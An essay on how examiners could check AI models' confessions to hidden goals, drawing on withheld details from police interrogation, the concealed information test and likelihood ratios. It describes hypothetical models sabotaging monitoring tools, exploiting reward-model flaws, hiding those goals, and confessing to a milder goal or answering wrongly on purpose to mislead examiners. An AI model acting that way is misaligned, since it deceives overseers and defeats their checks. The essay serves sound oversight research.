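# Can a model with no hidden goal guess the details that would confirm a confession?

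## What is a holdback detail, and why would a correct one support a confession?

A holdback detail is a fact that an investigator withholds from the person being questioned. If a suspect confesses and then supplies the fact without prompting, the confession becomes easier to believe, because only someone involved should have known it. Police have long tested confessions this way. Some researchers now want to ask AI models, and even pay them, to admit to hidden goals, which are aims a model pursues without telling its developers or users. The same check could apply to those confessions.

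Suppose a company keeps finding the same kind of flaw in code that its AI agents wrote. Several models worked on the code, and the logs do not show which of them introduced the flaws. The company offers each model a payment for admitting to a hidden goal. One accepts and says that it has been sabotaging its work on purpose. The flaws are all in software that records what AI agents do, but the examiner has not told any of the models this. When the examiner asks what it sabotaged, the model correctly names monitoring tools. However, this might also be one of the first guesses of a model with no hidden goal, if its training data included anything about how people expect a misaligned AI to behave. The examiner therefore still has to decide whether to believe the confession.

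### How police use withheld details

In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett describes the advice in the leading American interrogation manual, by Fred Inbau and John Reid. Investigators should keep certain facts from the public and list them in the case file, so that every officer knows what to withhold. When a suspect admits guilt, they should ask open questions such as "What happened next?" and compare the answers with the evidence. Once an officer has mentioned a fact to a suspect, police can no longer use it to test that suspect. According to the manual, the best kind of detail is one the police do not yet know. If a suspect says where the weapon is and officers then find it there, no officer can have fed the suspect the answer.

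This method has failed in many cases where DNA testing later cleared the person who confessed. Forty of the first 250 people cleared by DNA testing after conviction in the United States had falsely confessed. Garrett obtained trial or pretrial records for 38 of them. According to police, 36 of the 38 had given specific details of how the crime happened, and in 27 cases detectives stressed that the details matched other evidence or had never been public. Five years later, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) added 26 more false confessions, 24 of them with supposed inside information, and put the total at 62 of 66, or 94 percent.

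Garrett calls this contamination, meaning that the true detail reached the suspect through a leak, most often during the interrogation. The figures do not measure how often people confess falsely, and Garrett warns that DNA cases are not typical of false confessions. A confession full of mistakes is also less likely to convict anyone, so a sample of convicted people probably contains a disproportionate number of persuasive confessions. The cases do show that someone who was never at the crime scene can give an accurate, detailed confession.

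Jeffrey Deskovic's case shows how much weight a jury may put on such details. Deskovic was seventeen when a New York court convicted him of raping and murdering a schoolmate. Police said he had drawn an accurate diagram of three crime scenes, including details they had never made public. They also said he told them he had hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle, and that a search the next day found a Gatorade bottle cap. The prosecutor told the jury that detectives had kept their findings secret so that a suspect who revealed them could not later claim that the police had fed them to him, that he had heard rumours, or that he had used common sense. DNA testing in 2006 pointed to another man, who then confessed. The district attorney's office concluded that the police had either told Deskovic the facts or spread them around the community through their questioning.

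Contamination can occur without an officer reciting the facts. Eddie Joe Lloyd recalled a detective asking what kind of jeans the victim wore. Lloyd did not know and guessed Jordache, and the detective replied that they were Gloria Vanderbilt. Byron Halsey named a crowbar, then a hammer, then a chair as the tool used in a double murder before correctly naming a brick. The officer testified that nobody had suggested it. But a suspect who can keep guessing, and can tell from the questioner's reaction when a guess is wrong, will eventually guess correctly.

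People tend to discount a suspect's wrong answers, and nearly every long confession will impress someone who counts only the right ones. In at least 28 of the 38 cases, the suspect also said things that contradicted the known facts, and prosecutors explained these away. At Robert Miller's trial, the prosecutor conceded that Miller had thrown in "a lot of garbage" over thirteen hours of questioning, then asked how he could have known all the other little details.

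Garrett usually cannot show from the records how a detail got into a confession, so he argues by elimination. If the suspect was innocent and the details were specific and numerous, someone must have disclosed them. He quotes the psychologist Richard Ofshe and the criminologist Richard Leo, who hold that an innocent person contributes correct information only by "an unlucky guess", and that such guesses become less likely as the number of possible answers grows. This is reasonable for a teenage suspect and a detail as specific as a particular lump of concrete. But inferring contamination this way requires that the details be hard to guess, and an examiner cannot assume they are hard for a language model to guess.

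### The concealed information test

Psychologists have turned the withheld detail into a formal procedure called the concealed information test, earlier known as the guilty knowledge test. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* (Ambach, Assmann and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an envelope stolen from an office. The examiner asks whether the stolen object was a pencil sharpener, an envelope, a highlighter, a stapler or a roll of tape, and shows the five items one after another. The envelope is the true detail, and the other four items are false alternatives, called foils.

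While the items appear, instruments record the suspect's bodily responses, typically how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating. The suspect usually denies every item. The examiner then repeats this with other details of the crime and checks whether the suspect consistently responds differently to the true items than to the foils. The thief recognises the envelope and reacts to it, while an innocent person should find all five objects equally likely and have no reason to react to one more than another. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019) point out in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* that the test therefore detects memory, not lying. They write that Japan is the only country whose police use it widely.

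The American psychologist David Lykken made the method known with an experiment in 1959. He randomly assigned 49 male students to act out a murder, a theft, both or neither. In the "murder", a student lost a hand of poker to an assistant, pretended to kill him and hid the weapon in a desk. A questioner then read out six multiple-choice questions about each crime, such as which drawer held the weapon, and measured the student's skin response to every option. The questioner did not know the true answer to seven of the twelve questions. A student scored two points on a question if the true option drew the largest response and one point if it drew the second largest. More than six of the twelve possible points for a crime counted as guilty. According to the review *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, the test caught 88 percent of the guilty and misclassified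 none of the innocent.

Later work mostly supports this. In *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad pooled 80 laboratory studies and found an average effect size of 1.55. This means the average scores of people with and without the knowledge were about one and a half standard deviations apart, a large gap by the usual standards of psychology. The figure applies only to laboratory conditions, because they found just two published studies of real investigations.

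Ben-Shakhar and Elaad write that, as long as nothing has leaked, an innocent person's chance of failing depends only on the number of questions and the number of options. The examiner can therefore set that chance in advance. This also requires the wrong options to look as likely as the true one to someone who doesn't know the answer.

Either condition can fail in ordinary ways. In *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, Geven, Ben‐Shakhar and colleagues (2018) tested students who had a chance to cheat on a quiz, and used the answers to hard quiz questions as the concealed details. One question asked who wrote the book *Wishful Drinking*. Halfway through the study its author, Carrie Fisher, died, and news reports mentioned the book. Because this leak spoiled the item, the researchers threw out the data of 44 participants and replaced the question. *It's a match!?*, a paper on choosing items for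 the test, gives an example of a detail that can be guessed without a leak. A robber holds up a bank and escapes, and the question is whether he fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. The answer is by car, which is easy to guess, so the examiner has to check that the foils are balanced.

### From suspects to models

A language model has no skin response to measure, so an examiner would have to rely on its answers. A larger difference is that the concealed information test looks for knowledge in people who are trying to hide it, and an innocent suspect gains nothing by working out which item is true. If a model that has confessed is trying to convince the examiner, it will look for the best answer whether or not it has the hidden goal. Without the goal, it would then have a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly among five options only if the options gave it nothing to reason from.

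The check also requires the examiner to hold back at least one fact about the goal, such as what it favours or when the model acts on it. The examiner must have established this fact without the model's help and kept it out of the model's instructions, documents and training data. Researchers who deliberately train a known goal into a model to try out tests have such facts because they chose them. A developer who finds a suspicious pattern in its logs has only indirect evidence. A detective usually knows that a crime took place, but the developer may not know whether the model has a hidden goal at all.

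A detail must be correct to support a confession, but an error can suggest where the detail came from. Earl Washington's typed confession in a Virginia murder case said he removed the victim's halter top. The clothing from the scene included a sundress and no halter top, but an early police report had mentioned a halter top. Garrett suggests that officers may have passed their own error on to Washington. A model that repeats an examiner's mistaken belief would raise the same suspicion.

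A model might confess to a goal it does not have in order to get a payment, if the offer rewards the admission itself. A prompt might also pressure it to confess by taking the goal for granted and treating every denial as evasion. Or the model might simply comply, since developers train models to be helpful and the question plainly expects a yes. There are close parallels in the human cases. David Vasquez told detectives that he had stabbed the victim, but when one of them shouted that Vasquez had hanged her, he agreed. Washington confessed to every crime the police asked him about. Experiments are needed to find out how readily models give way like this.

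Proposals to pay models for admissions recognise, at least in outline, that some admissions may be false. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned model that is too weak to seize power and might prefer a bargain. The developer would put money into a foundation that looks after the model's interests, and in exchange the model would demonstrate its misalignment and stop sabotaging work. The proposal acknowledges that a model that was doing nothing wrong might accept anyway, "for no particular reason", and suggests paying only if the model really is scheming. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools can settle the question. Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports an early trial in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, with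 a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The trial concerned objections to tasks, so it provides little evidence about false confessions. The article also warns that a bounty of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could teach a model to scheme and keep the evidence. Under these deals, someone still has to tell a true admission from a false one, and until better tools arrive, withheld details are one of the few ways to do that.

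### Where a correct detail can come from

The confession from the model that named monitoring tools may be true. In that case, the model has the goal, has information about what it did, and reported it. The check is meant to identify models like this, called goal-holders.

The answer may also have leaked to the model through an engineer's bug report among the files it could read, an examiner's question that mentioned logging, or an account of the incident in its training data. This is contamination as Garrett describes it, and the remedies are much the same as for the police: keeping a full record of what the model has seen, asking open questions, and using a questioner who does not know the answer.

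The model might also have learned the detail by observing its own behaviour. Faulty training examples might have left it with a habit of writing bad logging code, without any aim behind it. If the model can read its past work, or write new code and inspect it, it can notice the pattern and describe it correctly, as could an engineer with the same files. Its report would then be good evidence of the habit but would do little to show that the model has a hidden goal.

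A model could also infer the detail without seeing a leak or examining its own work. It could reason that an AI with something to hide would want to weaken whatever watches it, and that monitoring tools are the obvious target. Garrett allows that an innocent suspect could guess the very general features of a crime, but he sets this possibility aside for most of his cases because the details were too odd and too many. A language model has far more background knowledge to guess from than those suspects did, much of it about how AI systems might misbehave.

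Deskovic's prosecutor told the jury that by keeping the facts quiet, the police had ruled out leaks, rumour and common sense. Secrecy can prevent leaks and rumours if everyone maintains it, but it cannot prevent someone from inferring a detail by common sense, which is why inference is the subject here. How much a correct detail supports a confession depends on how closely a model without the hidden goal could have guessed it.

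## How much does a correct detail prove if it could have been guessed?

A correct detail supports a confession to the extent that a model with the hidden goal is more likely to give it than a model without the goal. Forensic scientists measure this with the likelihood ratio. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, define it as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the model has the goal it confessed to, and the evidence is a correct answer about that goal. The first probability is the recall rate, which is how often a cooperating model with the goal gives the correct detail. The second is the guess rate, which is how often a model without the goal gives it.

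likelihood ratio = recall rate ÷ guess rate

Suppose models with the hidden goal would give the right answer 90 percent of the time. If models without the goal would give it 20 percent of the time, a correct answer is 4.5 times as likely to come from a model with the goal as from one without it, given equal numbers of each. If models without the goal would be right 60 percent of the time, it is 1.5 times as likely. If both kinds of model would be right equally often, the examiner learns nothing from the answer.

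The concealed information test depends on the same two rates. Keeping the details secret is meant to hold the guess rate down. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, the test also assumes that guilty people noticed the details and still remember them, which keeps the recall rate high.

Courts often describe the details that confirm a confession as knowledge that only the perpetrator could have. In *Perpetrator knowledge*, Jellema (2024) objects that, taken literally, this definition would make a correct detail conclusive proof of guilt. Jellema also objects that nobody can ever be certain a detail meets the definition, because an innocent person might have guessed it. Jellema proposes using the likelihood ratio instead, so that a detail can be strong or weak evidence.

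To use the ratio, the examiner also needs a prior, the probability that the model has the goal. The examiner should estimate this before the model answers any questions, taking the confession into account. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 1 percent becomes odds of 1 to 99.

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

### A test with five questions

Suppose the examiner in the sabotaged-code case writes five questions about the hidden goal, each with five options, and sets the pass mark at four in advance. A model that has the goal answers each question correctly with probability 0.9. It gets exactly four right with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.328, and all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.590, so it passes with probability 0.919. Before the test, the examiner puts the chance that the model has the goal at 1 percent, perhaps because many models will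 confess to anything when offered money.

The same calculation gives a goal-free model's chance of passing, which depends heavily on its guess rate.

| Guess rate per question | Chance that a goal-free model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the hidden goal after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 137 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.337 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.737 | 1.25 | 1.2% |

The test looks the same in all three rows, with the same number of questions, number of options and pass mark. Suppose an examiner starts with a 1 percent chance that the model has a hidden goal. If they assume a guess rate of 0.2 when it is really 0.8, they will report a 58 percent chance, when the correct figure is barely above 1 percent.

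The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, translates likelihood ratios into words. A ratio in the hundreds means the observations are "much more probable" under one account than the other. A ratio between about 1 and 3 means they do not help decide between the two. By this standard, a pass is strong evidence if the guess rate is 0.2 and close to useless if it is 0.6.

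Even a ratio of 137 leaves a lot of doubt when hidden goals are rare. If 100 of 10,000 models that have confessed have the goal, about 92 of them would pass, but so would about 67 of the 9,900 without it. Treating the ratio as odds of 137 to 1 that a model has the goal is the prosecutor's fallacy, which the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to warn against in their reports. Tests on people have the same limit. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* reports an average hit rate of 0.83 and an average false-alarm rate of 0.04 for the studies pooled by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad. That ratio of about 21 would raise a 1 percent prior to 17 percent.

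The number of options determines the guess rate only if the model is equally likely to pick any of them. The same question may also be hard for a small model and easy for a more capable one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. They gave it the options without the questions, and it chose correctly 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. After they trained it on similar sets of options, it reached 41 percent. A model that has confessed can also read the question, so it has more information to guess from. The examiner therefore has to measure the guess rate by giving the same questions and background information to models known not to have the goal.

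A correct detail is still some evidence even if a model might have guessed it. Dismissing it for that reason is what Jellema calls the fallacy of appeal to probability, which means treating an alternative explanation as true because it is possible. At a guess rate of 0.6, a goal-holder is still slightly more likely than a goal-free model to get each answer right, and this evidence adds up over enough questions. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, a goal-holder passes with probability 0.957 and a goal-free model with probability 0.051. A goal-holder is therefore about 19 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the 1 percent prior to 16 percent. These figures hold only if guessing one answer correctly makes a model no more likely to guess the others.

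### When one idea answers every question

The five questions might be about what kind of software the model sabotaged, what the flaws did, and when the model was most careful to hide them. A model with no hidden goal could infer all the answers from the idea that an AI with something to hide would weaken whatever watches it. It would answer that the software was monitoring tools, that the flaws made them miss events, and that it was most careful when a person was reviewing the code. Five correct answers would then show only that the model had thought of this idea.

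Suppose a goal-free model has a 0.6 probability of having this idea, and gets all five questions right when it does. Otherwise it guesses, with a 0.2 chance of getting each question right. Its chance of passing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.0067, or about 0.60. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls to about 1.5, and the 1 percent prior rises only to 1.5 percent.

Adding more questions of this kind would not help, because a goal-free model would still pass all of them at least 60 percent of the time. The ratio therefore can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Another question is useful only if its answer does not follow from the same idea.

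An examiner who measured the guess rate one question at a time would overestimate what a perfect score proves. Each question has a guess rate of 0.68, because a goal-free model has the idea 60 percent of the time and guesses correctly in a fifth of the remaining cases. The ratio for one correct answer is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.3. Multiplying five of these together gives a ratio of about 4 for a perfect score. But a goal-free model gets a perfect score with probability 0.600 and a goal-holder with probability 0.590, so the true ratio is slightly below 1. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts about the same error, which it calls "double-counting", when they combine findings that are not independent. To avoid it, the examiner can give goal-free models the whole test and count how many pass.

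In this example, exactly four correct answers would be much better evidence than five. A model with the hidden goal gets four right about a third of the time because its recall is imperfect, while a model without the goal almost always gets either all five or very few. This assumes that the idea yields every answer without error, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Still, an examiner should look at which answers were right as well as the total, and should not treat a perfect score on questions that share a theme as especially strong evidence.

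### Free recall and multiple choice

A model with no hidden goal has to come up with the detail itself when an examiner asks an open question, such as "What did you sabotage?", but only has to pick the most plausible option when the examiner offers a list.

Chandak and colleagues tested how closely multiple-choice scores and other grading methods match a reliable rule-based check of written answers. They gave the model Qwen2.5-7B a set of mathematics problems and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice scores had an agreement of 0.26. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Agreement was 0.97 when a small language model graded the written answers by comparing them with the correct ones. The experiment shows that a model can often pick out an answer it could not have produced, but it tested mathematical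 ability, so it does not measure how often a model could guess the details of a confession.

Open questions should therefore have lower guess rates, though perhaps still far from zero. Jellema points out that people guessing about a crime rely on what such crimes are usually like. In one Dutch case, a man confessed to dumping waste from drug production and correctly said it had gone into a hole. He later retracted the confession, saying he had been covering for someone else and had guessed the hole because that is how people usually get rid of such waste. Likewise, an AI could have sabotaged thousands of kinds of software, but if 40 percent of models with no hidden goal would say "monitoring tools", the likelihood ratio of that answer cannot exceed 2.5.

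Open questions also make it harder for a goal-holder to give the expected answer. It may describe its goal in broader terms than the examiner does, or mention a different part of it. Suppose an open question lowers the recall rate from 0.9 to 0.6 and the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.05. The ratio for a correct answer rises from 4.5 to 12, making it stronger evidence that the model has the goal. But a goal-holder now misses the question 40 percent of the time, so a wrong answer does less to rule the goal out.

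An examiner who uses both open and multiple-choice questions has to ask the open question first, because the list of options shows the model the true detail. Once a model has answered "monitoring tools" to the open question, choosing it from a list adds almost no evidence, since any model that gave the answer would choose it again.

### How lenient scoring raises the guess rate

Someone has to decide whether an answer to an open question matches the truth. In a Dutch murder case that Jellema describes, a witness correctly named the make of the getaway car but said the car was green or silver when it was blue. The court refused to treat this as inside knowledge. An examiner who counted the answer as a partial match would have given credit for the make alone, which is much easier to guess than the make and colour together.

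In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. Each had a different hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had also been trained not to admit it. Prasanna and colleagues then trained ordinary models, called students, to imitate the model organisms' answers to everyday requests. The students picked up the hidden behaviours and admitted to them more readily than the model organisms did.

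An AI auditor that did not know the behaviours read the students' answers and described what it thought each student was hiding. A grader that knew the truth marked each description as exact, partial or wrong, or recorded that the auditor had found nothing. A partial description was in the right general area but missed what made the behaviour specific. When the students' instructions told them to state their goal and never deny having one, 87 percent of the auditor's descriptions were at least partly right after it had read twenty answers. Even after fifty answers, only 49 percent were exact. For one student, the auditor typically noticed that it advocated for animal welfare but missed that it withheld information from users who might harm animals.

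Accepting partial matches would therefore make models with a hidden goal look much more successful, but it would also let through vague answers from models without one. Prasanna and colleagues trained another student on a model with no hidden behaviour and checked its supposed confessions against all 14 behaviours. An answer counted as a match if it merely mentioned or discussed the behaviour. The answers matched 12 of the behaviours at most 1.5 percent of the time, but matched the other two, encouraging users to become emotionally attached and subtle self-promotion, up to 16.5 percent of the time. When pressed to name a goal, the student often invented one about maximising user engagement or promoting its developer, which partly fits both. Students that really had these two behaviours named them 100 and 97 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio was only about 6.

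In the five-question test, suppose a lenient grader raises the recall rate from 0.9 to 1 and the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.6. Every goal-holder passes, but so do a third of goal-free models, and the likelihood ratio falls from 137 to about 3. The guess rate had much more room to rise than the recall rate. To prevent this, the examiner should write down what counts as correct before hearing any answers, and apply the same rule when measuring the guess rate.

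### What a wrong answer shows

The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is the probability that a model with the hidden goal gets the question wrong, divided by the probability that a model without one does. With a recall rate of 0.9 and a guess rate of 0.2, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, so one wrong answer divides the odds of a hidden goal by eight. With a guess rate of 0.8, it only halves them, because few models of either kind would miss such an easy question.

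A wrong answer counts against a confession if a model with the hidden goal would almost certainly have known the right one. Some researchers doubt that a missing detail can count against guilt. Jellema quotes Ofshe and Leo's argument that an innocent person cannot prove ignorance, so a confession without the right details is merely suspect. Jellema replies that a missing detail's weight depends on how strongly the examiner should have expected to find it. For example, if repeated, thorough tests of a drug find no toxic effects, it is reasonable to conclude that the drug is safe.

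Real culprits often do not know the right answer. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* notes that a culprit may not recognise a detail that was not memorable. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes the two published studies of real investigations, both using Israeli police cases. In one, the test wrongly flagged 2 percent of innocent suspects and missed 42 percent of guilty ones. In the other, it wrongly flagged 5 percent and missed 20 percent. A suspect's failure to react to the true details therefore divided the odds of guilt by only about two in the first study and five in the second. The examiners used about two questions per suspect, far fewer than researchers recommend, which may explain some of the misses.

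Prasanna and colleagues found far lower recall rates in a second version of the 14 model organisms, which researchers had trained by another method not to admit their behaviours. These models named the behaviour in only 0.3 percent of answers, even when their instructions forbade them to deny having a goal. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the training left the models largely unable to describe their own behaviour, although the models may have learned to hide it better. For models like these, a wrong answer is almost no evidence that the hidden behaviour is absent.

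A model with a hidden goal can guess when it doesn't know a detail, so it should not usually be right less often than a goal-free model by accident. But it could deliberately answer wrongly, perhaps to discredit its confession. Human suspects have similar tactics. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, let 120 students playing a murderer answer "yes" to false details, and told them that lying often would confuse the polygraph. If models with hidden goals answered wrongly often enough, a correct answer would be more likely from a goal-free model and would count against the confession. WhyDoMath's *The Interrogator's Fallacy* describes a related argument by Robert Matthews, who showed that a confession can sometimes make it more likely that the accused is innocent.

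A model that deliberately avoids right answers will score below chance, which can reveal that it is failing on purpose. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* describes a person who answered ten two-choice questions about adding up coins and got every one wrong. Someone who could not add and had to guess would do this about once in 1,024 attempts. With five options, wrong guesses are much more common, so it would take 31 in a row to be about as surprising. Such a run would show that the model could identify the right answers, but a model with no hidden goal could also work them out and avoid them.

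### Does a high prior make guessing harmless?

An examiner with strong independent evidence might not mind that the questions are easy to guess. Suppose the probability of a hidden goal is 90 percent before the test, a model with the goal would pass 90 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass 80 percent of the time by guessing. A pass raises the probability to 91 percent, which may be enough for a developer to act on, but the correct details added only one percentage point. The test could still be worth running, because a fail would lower the probability to 82 percent, assuming a model with the goal really would pass 90 percent of the time.

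The examiner also needs to check what the 90 percent is based on. If it is based partly on the model having already named monitoring tools, treating that answer as another correct detail would count it twice. If it is based on the flaws in the logs, a bad coding habit with no goal behind it might explain those flaws equally well.

The examiner might also be 90 percent sure that the model is hiding something, but much less sure that it is hiding the goal it confessed to. A model with a more dangerous goal could confess to a milder one and guess the details that the examiner expects. It would count as goal-free for the purpose of checking that confession, because it doesn't have the milder goal, and a high prior that it is hiding some goal would not rule out this possibility.

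## From what could a goal-free model work out the details?

A model with no hidden goal can base a good guess on four sources: general knowledge of AI systems, published research on hidden goals, information from its own training, and what the examiner reveals in the interview.

Suppose an examiner asks a model whether it secretly exploits flaws in the system that scored its training answers. Developers usually train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human judgements. The imitation is imperfect, so some bad answers get high scores. A model that had learned where these mistakes occur could aim for high scores instead of helping.

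Researchers have trained a model to have a hidden goal, so the true details are on record. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and to Python code with camelCase variable names, although snake_case is the convention. They are also said to give lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a language model on made-up articles describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An examiner could hold back any of these facts, but some are much easier to guess than others.

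### General knowledge of how AI systems behave

A goal-free model could start from what people have written about reward models. Reward models imitate human raters, and people tend to like praise and agreement, so the model could answer that it flatters users because flattery scores well. This would be a sensible guess about almost any chatbot. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the exploitation of reward models as a known issue in frontier models that contributes to such flattery. The same reasoning could explain the secrecy, since developers would presumably penalise a model for admitting that it games its scores, but it would not lead the model to guess the detail about chocolate.

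Common sense can also make a model look as if it knows itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had models choose between products such as washing machines on behalf of invented characters, then report how much weight they had given to noise, price and other features. Before any training on the characters' preferences, every model except the smallest gave reports that matched its choices better than chance, and larger models did better. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

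### How well general knowledge predicts a particular model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models that describe their own behaviour know anything specific to themselves. They used nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user's mistaken correction, cheating for points in an exam, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and serious misconduct such as blackmail. The other two measured how often an airline-booking agent broke company policy and how often it passed a customer to a human.

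Each evaluation measured how often a model did something in a range of situations. In the test of mistaken corrections, for example, Blandfort and Pawar counted how often the model gave up a correct answer in each of many academic subjects. They also asked the model to predict these rates, and correlated its predictions with the actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they were no help.

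Blandfort and Pawar ran this on twelve models from six companies, counting three frontier models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They also ran controls that replaced the model's prediction about itself. In one, the model answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". In another, they averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and compared the average with the first model's behaviour.

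| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The model's answers about itself came last in both rows. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that asking a model about itself helped. With the exact questions, its predictions fitted its own behaviour (+0.27) barely better than other models' behaviour (+0.25). A model shown its own measured record from other situations reached a correlation of +0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same record.

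Blandfort and Pawar found one small result in favour of self-knowledge. When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions still had a correlation of +0.12 with their behaviour after adjusting for how other models behaved. The researchers point out that careful reading of the questions could explain this. They also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before training.

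Frontier models showed no detectable advantage. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact questions, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest advantage. But the frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted their own, which suggests that any advantage came from a better general understanding of AI assistants.

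Suppose an examiner checking a confession held back the list of subjects in which the model cheats most, and the model named them correctly. If other models would have named the same subjects, the correct answer is no evidence that the confession is true.

The exam test is the closest match to the model that exploits its scoring system. Each question showed how many points every option was worth, and the highest-scoring option was one the model believed to be wrong. The other models' average behaviour predicted which subjects a model would cheat in, with a correlation of +0.89. Only about a tenth of the reliable variation was specific to the model. For the airline agent's policy violations, close to 97 percent of it was, so knowing how other models behave would help little in guessing those details.

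The study measured rates of behaviour in models that had no known secret to confess. It reported correlations, which don't show how often a model would guess a detail correctly. Even when given the exact questions, models making generic predictions typically reached less than a third of the correlation that measurement noise allowed. General knowledge seems to give a model a rough picture of how AI systems misbehave, which would help with a broad question but much less with a precise one.

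However, the figures may understate what a confessing model could guess. On the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models asked about themselves from a description gave rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when asked about AI agents in general. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent for a question that differed only in its subject. A goal-free model that has already confessed has no denial to keep up, so it may use its general knowledge more freely.

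### Published research on hidden goals

A model could also answer from memory of an experiment. If asked whether it exploits flaws in its scoring system, it might recognise the set-up used by Marks and colleagues, remember the chocolate, and offer it as its own secret. Almost nobody could have guessed that detail before their paper appeared, but it is now one of the paper's leading examples. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues also released a copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and the documents describing the flaws. Any developer who trains on text from the web may include some of this material in the training data.

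A model can name the flaws after only reading about them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their copy at each stage of training, including after it had read the documents but before anyone had trained it to exploit anything. At that stage, indirect prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about "the assistant", already drew out statements about the reward models' supposed flaws. Marks and colleagues found that their model, at the same stage, exploited the flaws about as often as an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. Judging by its behaviour, that model was goal-free, and it had read every detail an examiner might ask about.

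Researchers already have to account for what a model may have learned about published hidden behaviours. Prasanna and colleagues took their 14 hidden behaviours from *AuditBench* (2026), a public collection of model organisms. They note that the knowledge of their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ends before AuditBench appeared. A newer auditor might have recognised a behaviour from the published list after seeing only a trace of it. A newer model under questioning could do the same with a hint from the examiner.

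If a paper describes the model the examiner is questioning, the detail has leaked through ordinary contamination. A goal that arose by accident in a company's own training will not be in any paper. The literature still helps a goal-free model guess, because it shows which goals researchers consider likely. Marks and colleagues chose their model's hidden goal because they thought it a realistic threat. If they are right, real hidden goals will tend to resemble the published one, and a goal-free model that borrows the general idea will often be correct.

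A goal-free model will do worse if it borrows the specifics from the literature too. A model that names chocolate when the evidence against it concerns something else has probably taken its answer from there. The error points to its source, as the halter top did in Earl Washington's confession.

### What a model can infer from its own training

A model can infer some of what its training rewarded from its own behavior. A goal-free model might notice that it tends to end its answers with unrequested advice, conclude that this must have scored well, and present it as the flaw in the reward that it exploits.

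Sheshadri and colleagues published an exchange in which a user remarks that the assistant gave a figure both as a percentage and as odds, and that its documentary recommendations felt tacked on. The model, which had not yet learned to hide its goal, blames flaws in the reward models for both habits. It had learned to exploit a flaw that rewarded recommending films. But the user had already pointed out the habits, and a model with no hidden goal could have offered the same explanation.

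Marks and colleagues distinguish a model that has this goal from one that has only kept the habits its training rewarded. Only the model with the goal would adopt a new habit after learning that reward models score that habit highly. But both would put chocolate in recipes, and both could notice this in their own answers and report it.

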